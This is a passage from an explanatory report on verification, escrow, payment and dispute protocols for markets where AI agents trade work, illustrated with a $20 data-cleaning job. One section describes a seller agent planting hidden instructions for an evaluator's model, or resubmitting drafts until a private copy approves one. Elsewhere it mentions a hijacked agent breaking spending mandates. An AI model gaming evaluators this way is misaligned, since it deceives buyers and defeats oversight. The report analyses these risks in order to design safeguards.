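Gabbay's paper sets out the mathematics but does not report proving times. A rule about equal amounts would involve far less arithmetic than running a language model, but a rule that required a model's judgement would bring back most of the computation needed to prove inference.

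### Checking a random sample

The buyer can also pick some of the 10,000 records at random and check them by hand or with another program. If a share *b* of the records is bad, the chance of finding at least one bad record in *n* checks is about

1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*

| Bad records in the file | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 45% | 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6% | 26% |

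Finding no errors in a sample of 60 records is good evidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the file is bad, but weak evidence that fewer than 1 percent is. This is almost equally true for a file of 10,000 records and a file of a million, so sampling takes less work relative to the size of the job when the job is large.

The checks may still be too expensive for this buyer. If a person takes 30 seconds per record and earns $15 an hour, 60 checks cost $7.50, which is more than the $5 the buyer gains from an honest trade. A program that charges 2 cents per record would do them for $1.20.

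The seller must deliver the file, or at least a signed hash of it, before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise it could clean only those 60 records. The seller must also get only one attempt. A file with 1 percent bad records passes 60 checks about 55 percent of the time, so a seller that could keep asking for new samples would usually need only one or two. With 5 percent bad records, it would need about 22 samples on average.

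A sample of single records is also poor at finding duplicates, because each copy looks fine by itself. If the seller leaves 200 duplicate pairs in the file, the chance that 60 random records include both copies from any pair is below 1 percent. A program can find exact duplicates much more reliably by sorting the whole file. Deleted records can't appear in a sample of the clean file, so the buyer should pick records from the raw file and look for them in the clean one.

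The calculation also assumes the checker recognises every error. If it notices only half of the bad records, the chance of detecting a file with 5 percent bad records falls from 95 to 78 percent. A checker that wrongly rejects 1 percent of good records will find fault with a perfect file 45 percent of the time. The buyer should therefore agree in advance how many errors it will tolerate, and recheck any record the checker rejects.

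The buyer can avoid relying on the checker's knowledge by hiding records with known answers in the raw file. For example, it could take 60 correct records, delete their postcodes, and check the seller's entries against the originals. This works only if the seller can't tell these records from the others.

Sampling can make proofs cheaper too. If the seller's model handles each record separately, the seller could prove its work on only the 60 sampled records. At 200 tokens per record, this would take three of Solberg's proofs and cost about 19 cents instead of $31. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples layers of the model instead, and includes one run on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. For that model, a sample of eight layers would have only a 10 percent chance of catching a provider that had tampered with a single layer.

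*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and has the provider reveal only one path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the path took about 12 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to produce. Most of the computation remains unchecked, so the buyer gets much weaker evidence than a full proof would provide.

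### Work that nobody can test on delivery

The buyer can check a postcode against a directory on the day the file arrives, but it may have to wait years to find out whether advice about a five-year lease was good. Even then, the outcome could be due to luck. Suppose one adviser's yes-or-no forecasts are right 55 percent of the time and another's are no better than a coin toss. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 600 forecasts, and a seller with a disposable identity could change its name long before then.

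A program can check some parts of a research report, such as whether the sources exist, the calculations add up and the code runs. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the report left out the most important study. The agent's earlier work is only a limited guide here, because its output can vary from one job to the next.

The parties therefore need an evaluator, who may also decide when an escrow releases the payment. A human expert might need an hour to review a report properly, which a $20 job can't pay for. A language model is much cheaper, and a proof could show which model was used, what instructions and report it was given, and what verdict it returned. But this again proves only that a computation ran as specified, not that the evaluator's judgement was sound.

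A seller can also write for the evaluator instead of the buyer. It might hide instructions to the evaluator's model in the report, or keep rewriting a poor report until a private copy of the model approves it. If the model wrongly approves one poor draft in 20 and each draft costs 10 cents, the seller spends about $2 on average to get a poor report through. Keeping the choice of evaluator secret until the work is submitted makes this harder, but then an honest seller can't know in advance what standard it has to meet.

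Several evaluators are better than one if they make different mistakes. If three independent evaluators are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority decision is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies of the same model may make the same mistakes and do little better than one. Three evaluators that secretly belong to the seller's owner don't help.

The buyer therefore needs a reason to trust the evaluator. Unlike a seller with a new name, an established evaluator has other customers to lose. But if bad advice goes undetected for five years, so does the evaluator's mistake in approving it.

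## Payment protocols that tie payment to delivery

In the $20 job, an evaluator's verdict is little help to the buyer if the seller already has the money and can discard its identity. Payment protocols are therefore designed to make payment and delivery depend on each other.

### Fair exchange

*Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) roughly defines an exchange as fair if either each side gets what the other promised or neither side gains anything, even if one of them cheats. In the $20 job, either the buyer gets the clean file and the seller gets $20, or the seller keeps the file and the buyer keeps its money.

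The buyer and seller cannot guarantee by themselves that either both get what they want or neither does. Suppose they take turns sending messages, and may split or encrypt the file and the payment however they like. Before the first message, neither side can get what it wants, and after the last one, both can. But each message gives new information only to the side that receives it. So some message must give one side everything it needs while the other is still waiting for something, and the side that has everything can then stop. Encrypting the file doesn't help, because the two sides then face the same problem over the key.

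A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* pointed out that the impossibility result holds even if every message arrives. In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner argued formally for the impossibility by comparing fair exchange with consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree. In a fair exchange, both sides must agree on whether the trade went through. Computer scientists already knew that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement if messages may take any length of time and one participant may fail, because the others cannot tell a failed computer from a slow one. A fair exchange protocol for two parties would provide such a procedure, so it cannot exist either. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in networks where messages arrive on schedule, fair exchange is impossible unless everyone trusts some identified participant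 in advance.

A trusted third party makes the problem easy. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other simultaneously. A third party collects both digital identity cards before forwarding either. An escrow can do the same with the $20 and the clean file. A blockchain can also serve as the third party if both sides trust it to run a published program, so escrow on a blockchain doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

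A third party that handles every trade is expensive and can hold up the whole market if it goes offline. In 1997, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed "optimistic" exchange, in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. A simple version for the $20 job would work as follows:

1. The buyer signs a promise of $20. The seller cannot cash it, but the third party can turn it into a payment.
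2. The seller checks the promise and sends the clean file.
3. The buyer sends an ordinary payment. If both sides are honest, the third party never hears about the job.
4. If the buyer doesn't pay, the seller gives the third party the promise and the file. The third party pays the seller and makes sure the buyer gets the file.
5. If the file never arrives, the buyer asks the third party to cancel the promise. The third party records this so that nobody can cash the promise later.

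Asokan, Shoup and Waidner present an optimistic protocol for exchanging digital signatures, which could represent valuables such as electronic cheques or airline tickets. Either party can always bring the exchange to a timely and fair end without the other's help, so neither can stall it by going silent.

A protocol that is perfectly fair in this sense could still exchange $20 for a bad file, because a file can match the promised hash without being clean.

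### Payment in parts

Without a third party, the two sides can still reduce how much either can steal by splitting the $20 job into twenty parts. The buyer pays $1 before each part, and the seller spends 90 cents doing it, for a profit of 10 cents.

A seller that takes the $1 for a part and quits without delivering it saves 90 cents but gives up 10 cents of profit on each later part. At part 11, nine parts remain, so the seller would save and lose the same amount. From part 12 on, it saves more than it loses. A seller that completes the job makes $2. One that quits at part 12 makes $2.10, which is $1.10 from the first eleven parts plus the $1 for the twelfth, and one that quits at part 20 makes $2.90.

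A buyer that foresees this won't pay for parts 12 to 20. But then the seller can expect payment for only eleven parts, which makes it unsafe to pay for the last nine of those too.

| Parts the buyer is willing to pay for | Parts at which the seller gains by quitting | Parts left if the buyer refuses to pay for those |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 to 20 | 11 |
| 11 | 3 to 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 |

The buyer therefore doesn't pay for even the first part. Paying after each part has the same problem with the roles reversed. The buyer would save $1 by not paying for the last part, so the seller would refuse to do that part and, by the same reasoning, every part before it.

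This reasoning holds only if both sides know where the job ends, as they do with a file of 10,000 records, and each expects the other to cheat whenever cheating is profitable. If there were always at least a 90 percent chance of another part, the seller's expected future profit would be at least 90 cents and it would keep working.

Smaller parts make the unravelling matter less, though they don't stop it. Many buyers would accept the risk at 1 cent a part, and the main obstacle would then be the cost of making each payment.

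### How x402 works

Agents already buy data and computing in very small amounts through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses 402 "Payment Required", a web status code that had been unused since the web's early days. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, almost all in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Monthly volume has fallen since its peak in late 2025.

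If the seller in the $20 job accepted x402, the usual sequence would be:

1. The buyer requests the work. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price and the account to pay.
2. The buyer signs a payment authorisation and sends the request again.
3. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the payments, to check the signature and the buyer's balance.
4. The server does the work.
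5. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain.
6. The server delivers the file.

The check in step 3 shows that the buyer had the money at that moment but doesn't lock the money. Sellers can also arrange the last three steps differently, which changes who bears the risk.

| Order | What the seller risks | What the buyer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Work, payment, delivery | The payment fails after the seller has spent $18 | The seller takes $20 and withholds the file |
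| Work, delivery, payment | The payment fails after the buyer has the file | Paying for a bad file |
| Payment, work, delivery | Nothing once the payment is final | The seller takes $20 and does nothing |

A service that charges by the amount of text a language model generates often delivers before it collects payment, because it doesn't know the price until the model finishes.

### What the tests of x402 found

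Ling and colleagues identified five guarantees that a sound x402 payment should provide and tested Coinbase's official software, their own merchant account and a commercial deployment from Thirdweb.

| Guarantee | Test result |
|---|---|
| An authorisation pays only for the item the buyer requested | Failed in 100 of 100 rounds |
| An authorisation pays for only one delivery | Failed in 3 of 50 rounds |
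| The payment covers the price | The service answered 50 requests and collected payment for 4; 98 percent of the value went unpaid |
| Every delivery has a confirmed payment | The service answered 50 requests and collected payment for 5; 87 percent of the value went unpaid |
| Costly work starts only after the payment is confirmed or locked | Failed in the two tests of 50 requests |

The failure in all 100 rounds comes from the protocol itself. The buyer's signature covers the recipient and the amount but not the item, so it is also valid for any other item the seller offers at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, but a buyer might get something that was sold out or restricted. Ling and colleagues found that 38 percent of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's registry offered several items at the same price. They propose including a hash of the full request in what the buyer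 signs.

The two tests with the largest losses used a scheme in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller later charges for actual use. Only 39 listed resources, or 0.8 percent, used this scheme, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical x402 seller loses. Blockchain records showed a settlement failure rate of about 0.02 percent and no duplicate payments, but they don't capture these losses either, because an unpaid delivery leaves no payment to record.

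Charging by the length of the visible reply creates a separate problem, since a reasoning model may also do a lot of hidden work. Suppose the same visible reply can cost the seller either 1 cent or 9 cents to produce. A price of 1 cent covers a ninth of the higher cost, and a price of 9 cents is nine times the lower one. A price of 3 cents is three times the lower cost and a third of the higher one. Ling and colleagues prove that if the possible costs run from *C*min to *C*max, any price based only on the visible reply can be too high or too low by a factor of at least √(*C*max/*C*min), which is 3 in this example.

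A seller could avoid this limit by charging for the hidden work, but the buyer would then need to trust the usage figures. When an agent reports a provider's usage figure to the intermediary that bills the agent, the proof described in *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the figure matches the one in the provider's reply. The paper assumes the provider is honest, so the proof doesn't help if the provider inflated the figure.

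In *SoK*, a review of agent-market infrastructure, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of payment order more directly. They ran the official x402 software on a private test blockchain, with a service that hashed a document.

| Arrangement | Work done but not paid for | Payment used for the wrong item | Paid for but not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default order | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
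| Payment first | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Payment first, with the request included in the signature | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

In the default order, the service did the work before collecting payment. When collection failed, it withheld the reply, so neither side got anything useful. Taking payment first protected the service, but when the service failed, the buyer had paid for nothing, and retrying did not fix this. Because the researchers designed each case to provoke a particular failure, the results show which losses can occur under each arrangement, not how often they happen.

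When the buyer pays first, the buyer has to trust the seller. In every arrangement, the seller relies on the facilitator to check and submit payments correctly. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled payments for 195 of the 263 active merchants on Base, the blockchain that carries the most x402 payments. A fault at that company could affect most of those merchants at once.

### A402

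*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the seller can collect payment only by giving the buyer what the buyer needs to read the result. The protocol builds on payment channels. To open a channel, a buyer locks money on a blockchain. The two sides then privately sign updated balances after each payment and put only the final balance on the blockchain. This makes small payments cheap, but an ordinary channel records only balances, so one side still has to risk going first.

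A402 adds trusted hardware and an adaptor signature. An adaptor signature starts out incomplete, and only someone with a secret number can complete it. Anyone who has both versions can then calculate the secret. In a much simplified example, if the incomplete signature contains the number 41 and the secret is 17, the completed signature contains 58, and subtracting 41 from 58 reveals the secret. Real signatures use numbers far too large to guess.

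For the $20 job, A402 would work as follows:

1. A program called the vault manages the buyer's channel inside trusted hardware. It sets aside $20 and sends the raw file to the seller.
2. The seller's approved program, also inside trusted hardware, cleans the file. It then generates a secret number and encrypts the clean file with it.
3. The program sends the vault the encrypted file and an incomplete payment signature tied to the same secret.
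4. The vault checks the signature and authorises the payment, which the seller can collect only by revealing the secret.
5. The seller normally sends the secret to the vault, which decrypts the file and credits the $20. If the seller instead claims the money on the blockchain, the completed signature becomes public and the vault calculates the secret from it.

If the seller doesn't reply to the job in time, the vault returns the $20 to the buyer's balance. If the vault stops responding, either side can close the channel through the blockchain.

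The protection depends on the seller's hardware. A seller who broke into it could encrypt the untouched file and still produce a valid signature. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can do this and leave hardware flaws out of their analysis, so the buyer still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program that runs on it.

The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second. Average response times ranged from 341 to 370 milliseconds, including a fixed 200-millisecond delay that simulated the service's work. Everything ran on one 192-core server with simulated network delays, so these figures mainly show that the protocol adds little time.

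Li and colleagues also compared fees on Ethereum, assuming a gas price (the fee per unit of computation) of 20 gwei and an ether price of $2,000. Opening and closing an A402 channel cost $3.35, however many payments it carried. x402, as they modeled it, cost 90 cents to set up and 94 cents per payment, or about $95 for 100 payments. The channel was cheaper overall for three or more payments.

For two strangers who trade only once, a channel would cost $3.35, more than the seller's $2 profit, while a single x402 payment would cost $1.84. A402 has another mode that suits strangers better, in which the buyer deposits money in the vault and spends it with many sellers. Depositing and withdrawing cost $2.05 in total.

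The comparison with Ethereum also makes x402 look more expensive than it usually is. Ling and colleagues found that Base and Solana carried 89 percent of x402 payments. They also report a median price of 1 cent for one large group of services, mostly AI tools. Nobody could sell these services at that price if each payment cost 94 cents.

### ERC-8183 and its evaluator

ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, needs no special hardware because an evaluator decides whether to release the money. In the $20 job, the buyer locks $20 in a program on the blockchain and names the evaluator. The seller then submits a reference to the clean file. The program pays the seller if the evaluator approves the submission and refunds the buyer if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the buyer can take the money back.

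The buyer chooses the evaluator, who doesn't have to put up a deposit. A buyer could name an account it secretly controls, take the clean file, reject it and recover the $20. A seller should therefore work only if it has its own reason to trust the evaluator.

Sun and colleagues tested the escrow on jobs with a single correct answer, computing the hashes of four documents. They compared three ways of controlling the payment.

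| Who can release the payment | Incorrect work paid for | Correct work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, without any automatic check | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, through a program that checks the answer | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The seller, through the same checking program | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

In tests where some evaluators were made to approve incorrect work, the escrow paid for all of it because it doesn't check the work. The checking program prevented this, but when only an evaluator could start the check and it didn't cooperate, half the correct jobs still went unpaid. Letting the seller start the check solved that problem, as long as the seller did so before the deadline.

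The check also costs money. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units of gas, while checking a document on the blockchain used between 247,870 and 1,702,640. At the Ethereum prices in the A402 comparison, the approval would cost about $3 and the check $10 to $68. The documents were at most 42 kilobytes, and a file of 10,000 records would probably be larger. A cheaper blockchain would reduce these costs.

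Many jobs have no answer that a program can check, so Sun and colleagues also had 14 language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated. One of the better local models, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers rated below the cutoff and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. They passed all the models' verdicts, along with those of two committees of models, through the escrow, which carried out the verdict in all 3,840 settlements.

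Committees of models didn't reliably do better. When the researchers required a majority of three models instead of agreement between two, the number of poor answers approved rose from 17 to 34. The third model often approved bad work, and under majority rule it could help outvote a better model.

An honest seller can also lose its payment over a technicality. In another experiment, AI agents calculated the right hash in all 64 attempts, but nine of their final answers were in the wrong format. Under the strict rules, the escrow refunded all nine payments.

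Either side may later want to use the job as evidence, but the escrow records only that the evaluator approved something. ERC-8183 doesn't require the reference to the work to be a hash, so the same record could describe a cleaned file or an untouched one. The evaluator is the one party both sides must still trust, and the basic escrow has no way to hold it accountable for a bad decision.

### Refundable purchases

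For a flight or a repair appointment, the buyer may want its money back long after paying. An ordinary x402 payment is final, so the seller has to send a separate payment to refund it. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes an escrow for these purchases, modeled on credit card payments for hotel bookings, where the hotel places a hold on the money and collects it later.

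Suppose a buyer's agent wants to book a flight. The airline reserves a seat for a limited time, and the agent signs an offer that fixes the price and deadlines. The money then moves into an escrow program on a blockchain. When the airline issues the ticket, a company called the operator triggers payment, a step known as capture. If the airline can't issue the ticket, the operator cancels the hold on the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after the hold expires.

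The airline's reservation system and the blockchain keep separate clocks, which could leave the airline with a ticket it has issued and no payment. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines:

*t*issue + *M* < *t*hold ≤ *t*seat − δ

Here *t*issue is the deadline for issuing the ticket, *t*hold is when the hold expires and the buyer can reclaim its money, and *t*seat is when the reservation expires. *M* is the time needed to complete the payment, and δ allows for differences between the clocks. If the reservation lasts until 18:00 and *M* is five minutes, the hold could expire at 17:55 and the issuing deadline could be 17:49. A payment triggered at 17:49 would be final by 17:54, before the buyer could reclaim the money. If a network failure delays the payment past 17:55, the operator has to pay the airline itself.

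The evidence that triggers payment depends on what the buyer is purchasing.

| Purchase | What triggers payment | Time to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital assets on a blockchain | A program checks the transfer | None |
| Flights and shipped goods | The operator's software signs a receipt for what the seller's system reported | For example, 24 hours |
| On-site services and custom orders | The seller signs a statement that it delivered | For example, 72 hours |
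| Freelance work | The buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules on it | Until the ruling |

The receipt for a flight proves only that the operator's software claimed, at a particular time, that the airline had issued a ticket. The buyer can check that claim against the airline's own records. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the method auditable instead of verified.

The $20 job counts as freelance work, so the seller again depends on somebody's judgement. A buyer could take the clean file, say nothing, and reclaim the $20 if no arbiter ruled before the hold expired.

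After capture, the seller's own system calculates how much the buyer would get back by cancelling. The protocol relies on this system to report the correct amount, but a dishonest seller could set it to report that no refund is due. The refund comes first from the seller's account, then from money the operator has held back from the seller's earlier sales, and finally from the operator's own fund.

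The operator limits the refunds it might have to cover for each seller. It has to count a sale toward that limit when it makes the offer. If it counted only completed payments, a seller with $90,000 in possible refunds and a $100,000 limit could receive a hundred $1,000 offers at once, because each would fit within the limit on its own. The operator could then be responsible for $190,000.

The protocol still requires trust, mainly in the operator. The operator can trigger payment for something the seller never delivered, but it cannot send the escrowed money to an account of its choice. XDC AI, where all three of the protocol's designers work, would be the operator in the first deployment. As of August 2026, the designers had published a specification and a plan for testing it, but no measurements.

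## Deposits, liable owners and dispute resolution

An escrow protects the buyer only until it releases the payment. If the buyer in the $20 job later discovers that the seller invented the postcodes, the seller may already have disappeared. The buyer can then recover its loss only from money the seller left behind or from the seller's owner.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the buyer pays first and the seller has locked up a deposit of *D* dollars. An honest seller makes $2 and gets its deposit back. A cheat takes $20 but loses the deposit if somebody proves the cheating, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if 2 ≥ 20 − *pD*, that is, if *D* is at least 18/*p*.

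| Chance that cheating is proved | Smallest deposit that deters it |
|---|---|
| 90% | $20 |
| 60% | $30 |
| 30% | $60 |
| 10% | $180 |

A deposit works even if the seller plans to abandon its name after one job, because it forfeits the money whatever name it uses next. The size of the deposit needed depends heavily on the evidence. If receipts and a log raised the chance of proving cheating from 30 to 90 percent, the seller could lock up $20 instead of $60.

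The seller also needs a separate deposit for each unfinished job. If one $60 deposit covered ten jobs, the seller could cheat on all ten, gain $180 and lose at most $60. The seller's owner could also have an accomplice pose as one of the buyers and claim the deposit before the real victims did.

An honest seller gets its deposit back, but it can't use the money in the meantime. If buyers have 30 days to complain and money costs the seller 10 percent a year, locking up $60 costs 49 cents, about a quarter of the seller's profit. A seller that does 100 such jobs a day would have $180,000 locked up at any time. A $60 deposit on the five-year lease advice discussed earlier would cost the adviser at least $30 in interest before anyone could judge the work.

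### Deposits in the Gatta model

Gatta and colleagues include deposits in their model of reputation, as a share of the value an agent handles. They compare what an agent gains from cheating in a single period with what it gains from honest work. Cheating can't come out ahead on their simplified comparison if the deposit is larger than

[θ − *f* − κ/*v*(1,1)] / (1 − *a*)

As before, θ is the share a cheat can take, *f* is the honest agent's fee per dollar and κ is the cost of returning. An agent with the best possible reputation and the longest possible record handles *v*(1,1) in value per period, and *a* is the cost per period of keeping one dollar locked up.

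If θ = 0.8, *f* = 0.1, κ = 0.05, *v*(1,1) = 1 and *a* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.65/0.95, or about 68 percent. An agent that handles $100 would deposit $68.42. A cheat would take $80, lose the deposit, pay $5 to return and end up with $6.58. An honest agent would earn $10, pay $3.42 to keep the deposit locked up and also end up with $6.58.

The formula assumes that a cheat always loses its deposit. If a cheat loses it only with probability *p*, the denominator becomes *p* − *a*, and the required deposit rises to 76 percent of the value handled at *p* = 0.9 and to 260 percent at *p* = 0.3. The formula also leaves out the cost of doing good work, and that cost makes cheating more attractive.

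It also ignores future business, which usually has the opposite effect and reduces the deposit needed. In the earlier table, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and $100 of volume could make $65.54 by stealing and restarting, or $60 by staying honest. If a locked dollar costs 3 cents per period, the one-period threshold for this agent is 61 percent. But in the limiting case where each job barely changes an agent's reputation, the full calculation gives only about 8 percent. A deposit of that size costs the thief almost $8 and the honest agent about $2.40 over its whole future, which makes the two choices equally profitable. This reduction doesn't apply to a seller that expects no further business.

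Raising the deposit can make cheating relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because a cheat loses the deposit once, while an honest agent pays to keep it locked up in every period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a locking cost of 7.5 cents per dollar per period, keeping a dollar locked up forever costs $1.50 in today's money, which is more than losing the dollar. In the limiting case, Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the locking cost *a* is less than the fee *f*. They leave larger deposits, for which the locking cost exceeds the fee, to future work.

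A larger deposit can also lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because extra business earns them less after the cost of the deposit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. They suggest paying interest on it or accepting assets that have few other uses. The second option may not deter cheating, since a seller might not mind losing a token that nobody wants to buy.

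### Wrongful forfeiture and false claims

Whoever decides whether a seller has cheated will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an honest seller loses its deposit by mistake with probability *w*. Its expected profit falls to 2 − *wD*, and the deposit needed to deter cheating rises to 18/(*p* − *w*). If *w* is more than a tenth of *p*, any deposit large enough to deter cheating also drives out honest sellers, because they would expect a loss. A decision-maker that catches 90 percent of cheats can therefore wrongly punish at most 9 percent of honest sellers. If it catches 30 percent, the limit is 3 percent.

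The limit is a tenth because the seller's profit is a tenth of the price. This buyer would pay at most $25. At that price, *w* could be as high as 28 percent of *p*, but the buyer would gain nothing from the trade.

Language models don't yet look accurate enough to make these decisions alone. If Qwen3.5 9B decided who lost a deposit and erred as often as it did in Sun and colleagues' escrow experiments, *p* would be 0.74 and *w* would be 0.40, far above the limit at either price. Newer or larger models may do better, and a program can do much better when it can check the breach exactly, such as a missed deadline or a file with the wrong hash.

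Buyers may also lie. If the buyer receives the whole $60 deposit when a claim succeeds, and 5 percent of false claims succeed, a false claim is worth $3 on average. A buyer could threaten to make one unless the seller pays, and the seller would be better off paying anything up to $3, which is more than its profit on the job.

If buyers had to put up $3.16 and lost it when a claim failed, they could no longer expect to gain from a false claim. A cheated buyer with only a 30 percent chance of winning would still file, because it could expect to gain about $16. Buyers would also have less incentive to lie if they got back only their $20 and the rest of the payout went to someone neither side controlled.

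A judge who favours sellers lowers *p*, and one who favours buyers raises *w*, so the parties have to agree on a judge before the seller locks up any money.

An insurer or guarantor could put up the money for sellers that can't afford a deposit. If one job in 20 led to a $20 refund, the insurer would need to charge at least $1 per job, half the seller's profit. The insurance would compensate the buyer but wouldn't deter the seller unless the insurer could recover the money from the owner or refuse to cover that owner again. Doing either requires knowing who the owner is. The operator in the Agentic Settlement Protocol would face the same problem when it paid refunds from its own fund.

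### From an instruction to a disputed charge

Payment companies have begun to use signed mandates to link agents to their owners, starting with shopping agents. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits, or closed, meaning that it approves one exact purchase. If the owner in the $20 job isn't present when the agent buys, the process works as follows:

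1. The owner tells the buyer's agent to have the dataset cleaned for at most $25 and names two acceptable sellers.
2. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. An approval screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows them to the owner, who signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The seller sends a signed checkout, offering to clean the file for $20.
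4. The agent signs closed mandates tied to the hash of that checkout.
5. The company that holds the owner's payment details checks the payment mandate against the owner's limits and releases a credential for the payment. The seller checks the checkout mandate.
6. The payment processor charges $20. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.
7. The owner disputes the charge. An investigator recomputes the checkout's hash, checks the signatures and limits, and confirms that each receipt matches its mandate.

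If everything matches, the investigator has good evidence of what the owner approved and what each company saw. Ordinary code must do all the checks, even for a company that uses a language model to communicate.

AP2 instructs the agent not to present another open mandate until the seller or payment company has rejected the previous one, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule and spend $20 with each of the two sellers. To prevent this, the payment company would need to keep its own record of used mandates. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, in which case the receipts from those roles would not be independent of one another.

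Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) specifies a compatible format, which Mastercard developed with Google. It links three layers of signed records.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that issues the owner's payment credential | The owner's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the owner's device | About a year |
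| Intent | The owner's device | The limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Action | The agent | The exact payment, for the card network, and the exact order, for the seller | About 5 minutes |

The two parts of the last layer share a hash, so an investigator can confirm that the payment was for that order. If the owner approves the final order in person, the agent doesn't sign a third layer, and the owner's approval lasts about 15 minutes.

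One of Mastercard's examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can enforce the price limit and the choice of shop, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size only provide context. In the $20 job, software could enforce the $25 limit and the list of sellers, but not an instruction to repair every date.

In Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises an audit trail that lets the parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly. However, both specifications supply evidence but leave dispute resolution out of scope, so someone else has to decide what the evidence means and who pays.

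### Proof of authorisation and proof of good work

The first version of AP2 suggested what evidence would help in common disputes. The table applies its suggestions to the $20 job and adds a case of bad work, which AP2's list leaves out.

| What happened | Useful evidence | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approved the job but denies it to get a refund | The owner's signed mandate | The owner authorised the purchase |
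| The agent ordered the wrong service and the owner approved it | The signed order, showing the wrong service | The owner had a chance to notice |
| The agent broke the owner's limits | The mandate compared with the order | The agent exceeded its authority |
| The seller took the money and returned nothing | Proof of payment, with no confirmation of delivery | The seller probably didn't deliver |
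| A thief took over the owner's account | Records of how the thief logged in and signed | Whether the owner really signed |
| The seller returned a badly cleaned file | The order and both versions of the file | Nothing, until somebody judges the work |

AP2's designers want responsibility to fall on a user, merchant or card issuer in most cases. They offer this only as a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. In the short term, they expect companies to keep lists of the agents and merchants they accept. Removal from such a list could be a serious punishment, as it is for certificate authorities, if a removed merchant can't easily rejoin under another name.

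*VCAP-AP2*, an individual Internet-Draft by Stone (2026), would leave authorisation to AP2 and use a separate protocol to check delivery, direct escrow and hand over disputes. In a related draft, *ADRP*, Stone (2026) rejects the assumption that valid cryptographic evidence means a seller has met its contract.

The September revision of the IETF draft *ADRP* (2026) proposes automatic rulings for disputes about cryptographic evidence and arbitration for disputes about meaning. A program could decide whether the seller signed the returned file, while an arbitrator would decide whether an order to "clean" the file included fixing ambiguous dates. Both sides would sign an arbitration agreement in advance. The draft also proposes a searchable collection of past rulings, which could help agents write clearer orders.

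### Identifying the owner with x401

A key on an agent's mandate doesn't tell a stranger who the owner is. The identity company Proof designed x401 to answer that question over the web, in much the same way that x402 handles payment:

1. An agent requests something that the website protects. The site replies with code 401 and a description of the proof it wants.
2. The agent passes the request to the owner's digital wallet, which shows the owner what the site wants to know and what the agent wants to do.
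3. The owner approves, and the wallet returns signed proof tied to this particular request.
4. The agent sends the proof to the site, which checks it. According to Proof, the tie to the request prevents anyone from using the proof again elsewhere.

Under Proof's *x401* specification, each site has to choose for itself which kinds of agent identifier it accepts. Proof says that services also choose which issuers and levels of assurance to trust.

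Proof put x401 into production in October 2026. In an announcement that PYMNTS published, Proof says its wallet holds a person's verified legal identity and that a signature becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount, the recipient or other signed terms. Proof says the launch came weeks after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its marketplace. The announcement gives no evidence that the system has reduced fraud or settled disputes.

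In the $20 job, x401 would normally tell the seller who owns the buyer, because the buyer's agent calls the seller's service. The buyer would learn nothing about the seller's owner, even though it pays first and most needs someone to pursue. The buyer could reverse the roles by making sellers submit their offers to a website it controls and requiring proof there. AP2 also favors the seller, since its mandates mainly protect merchants from owners who deny a purchase. Buyers who pay by card rely on the card network and the seller's payment processor to know who the seller is.

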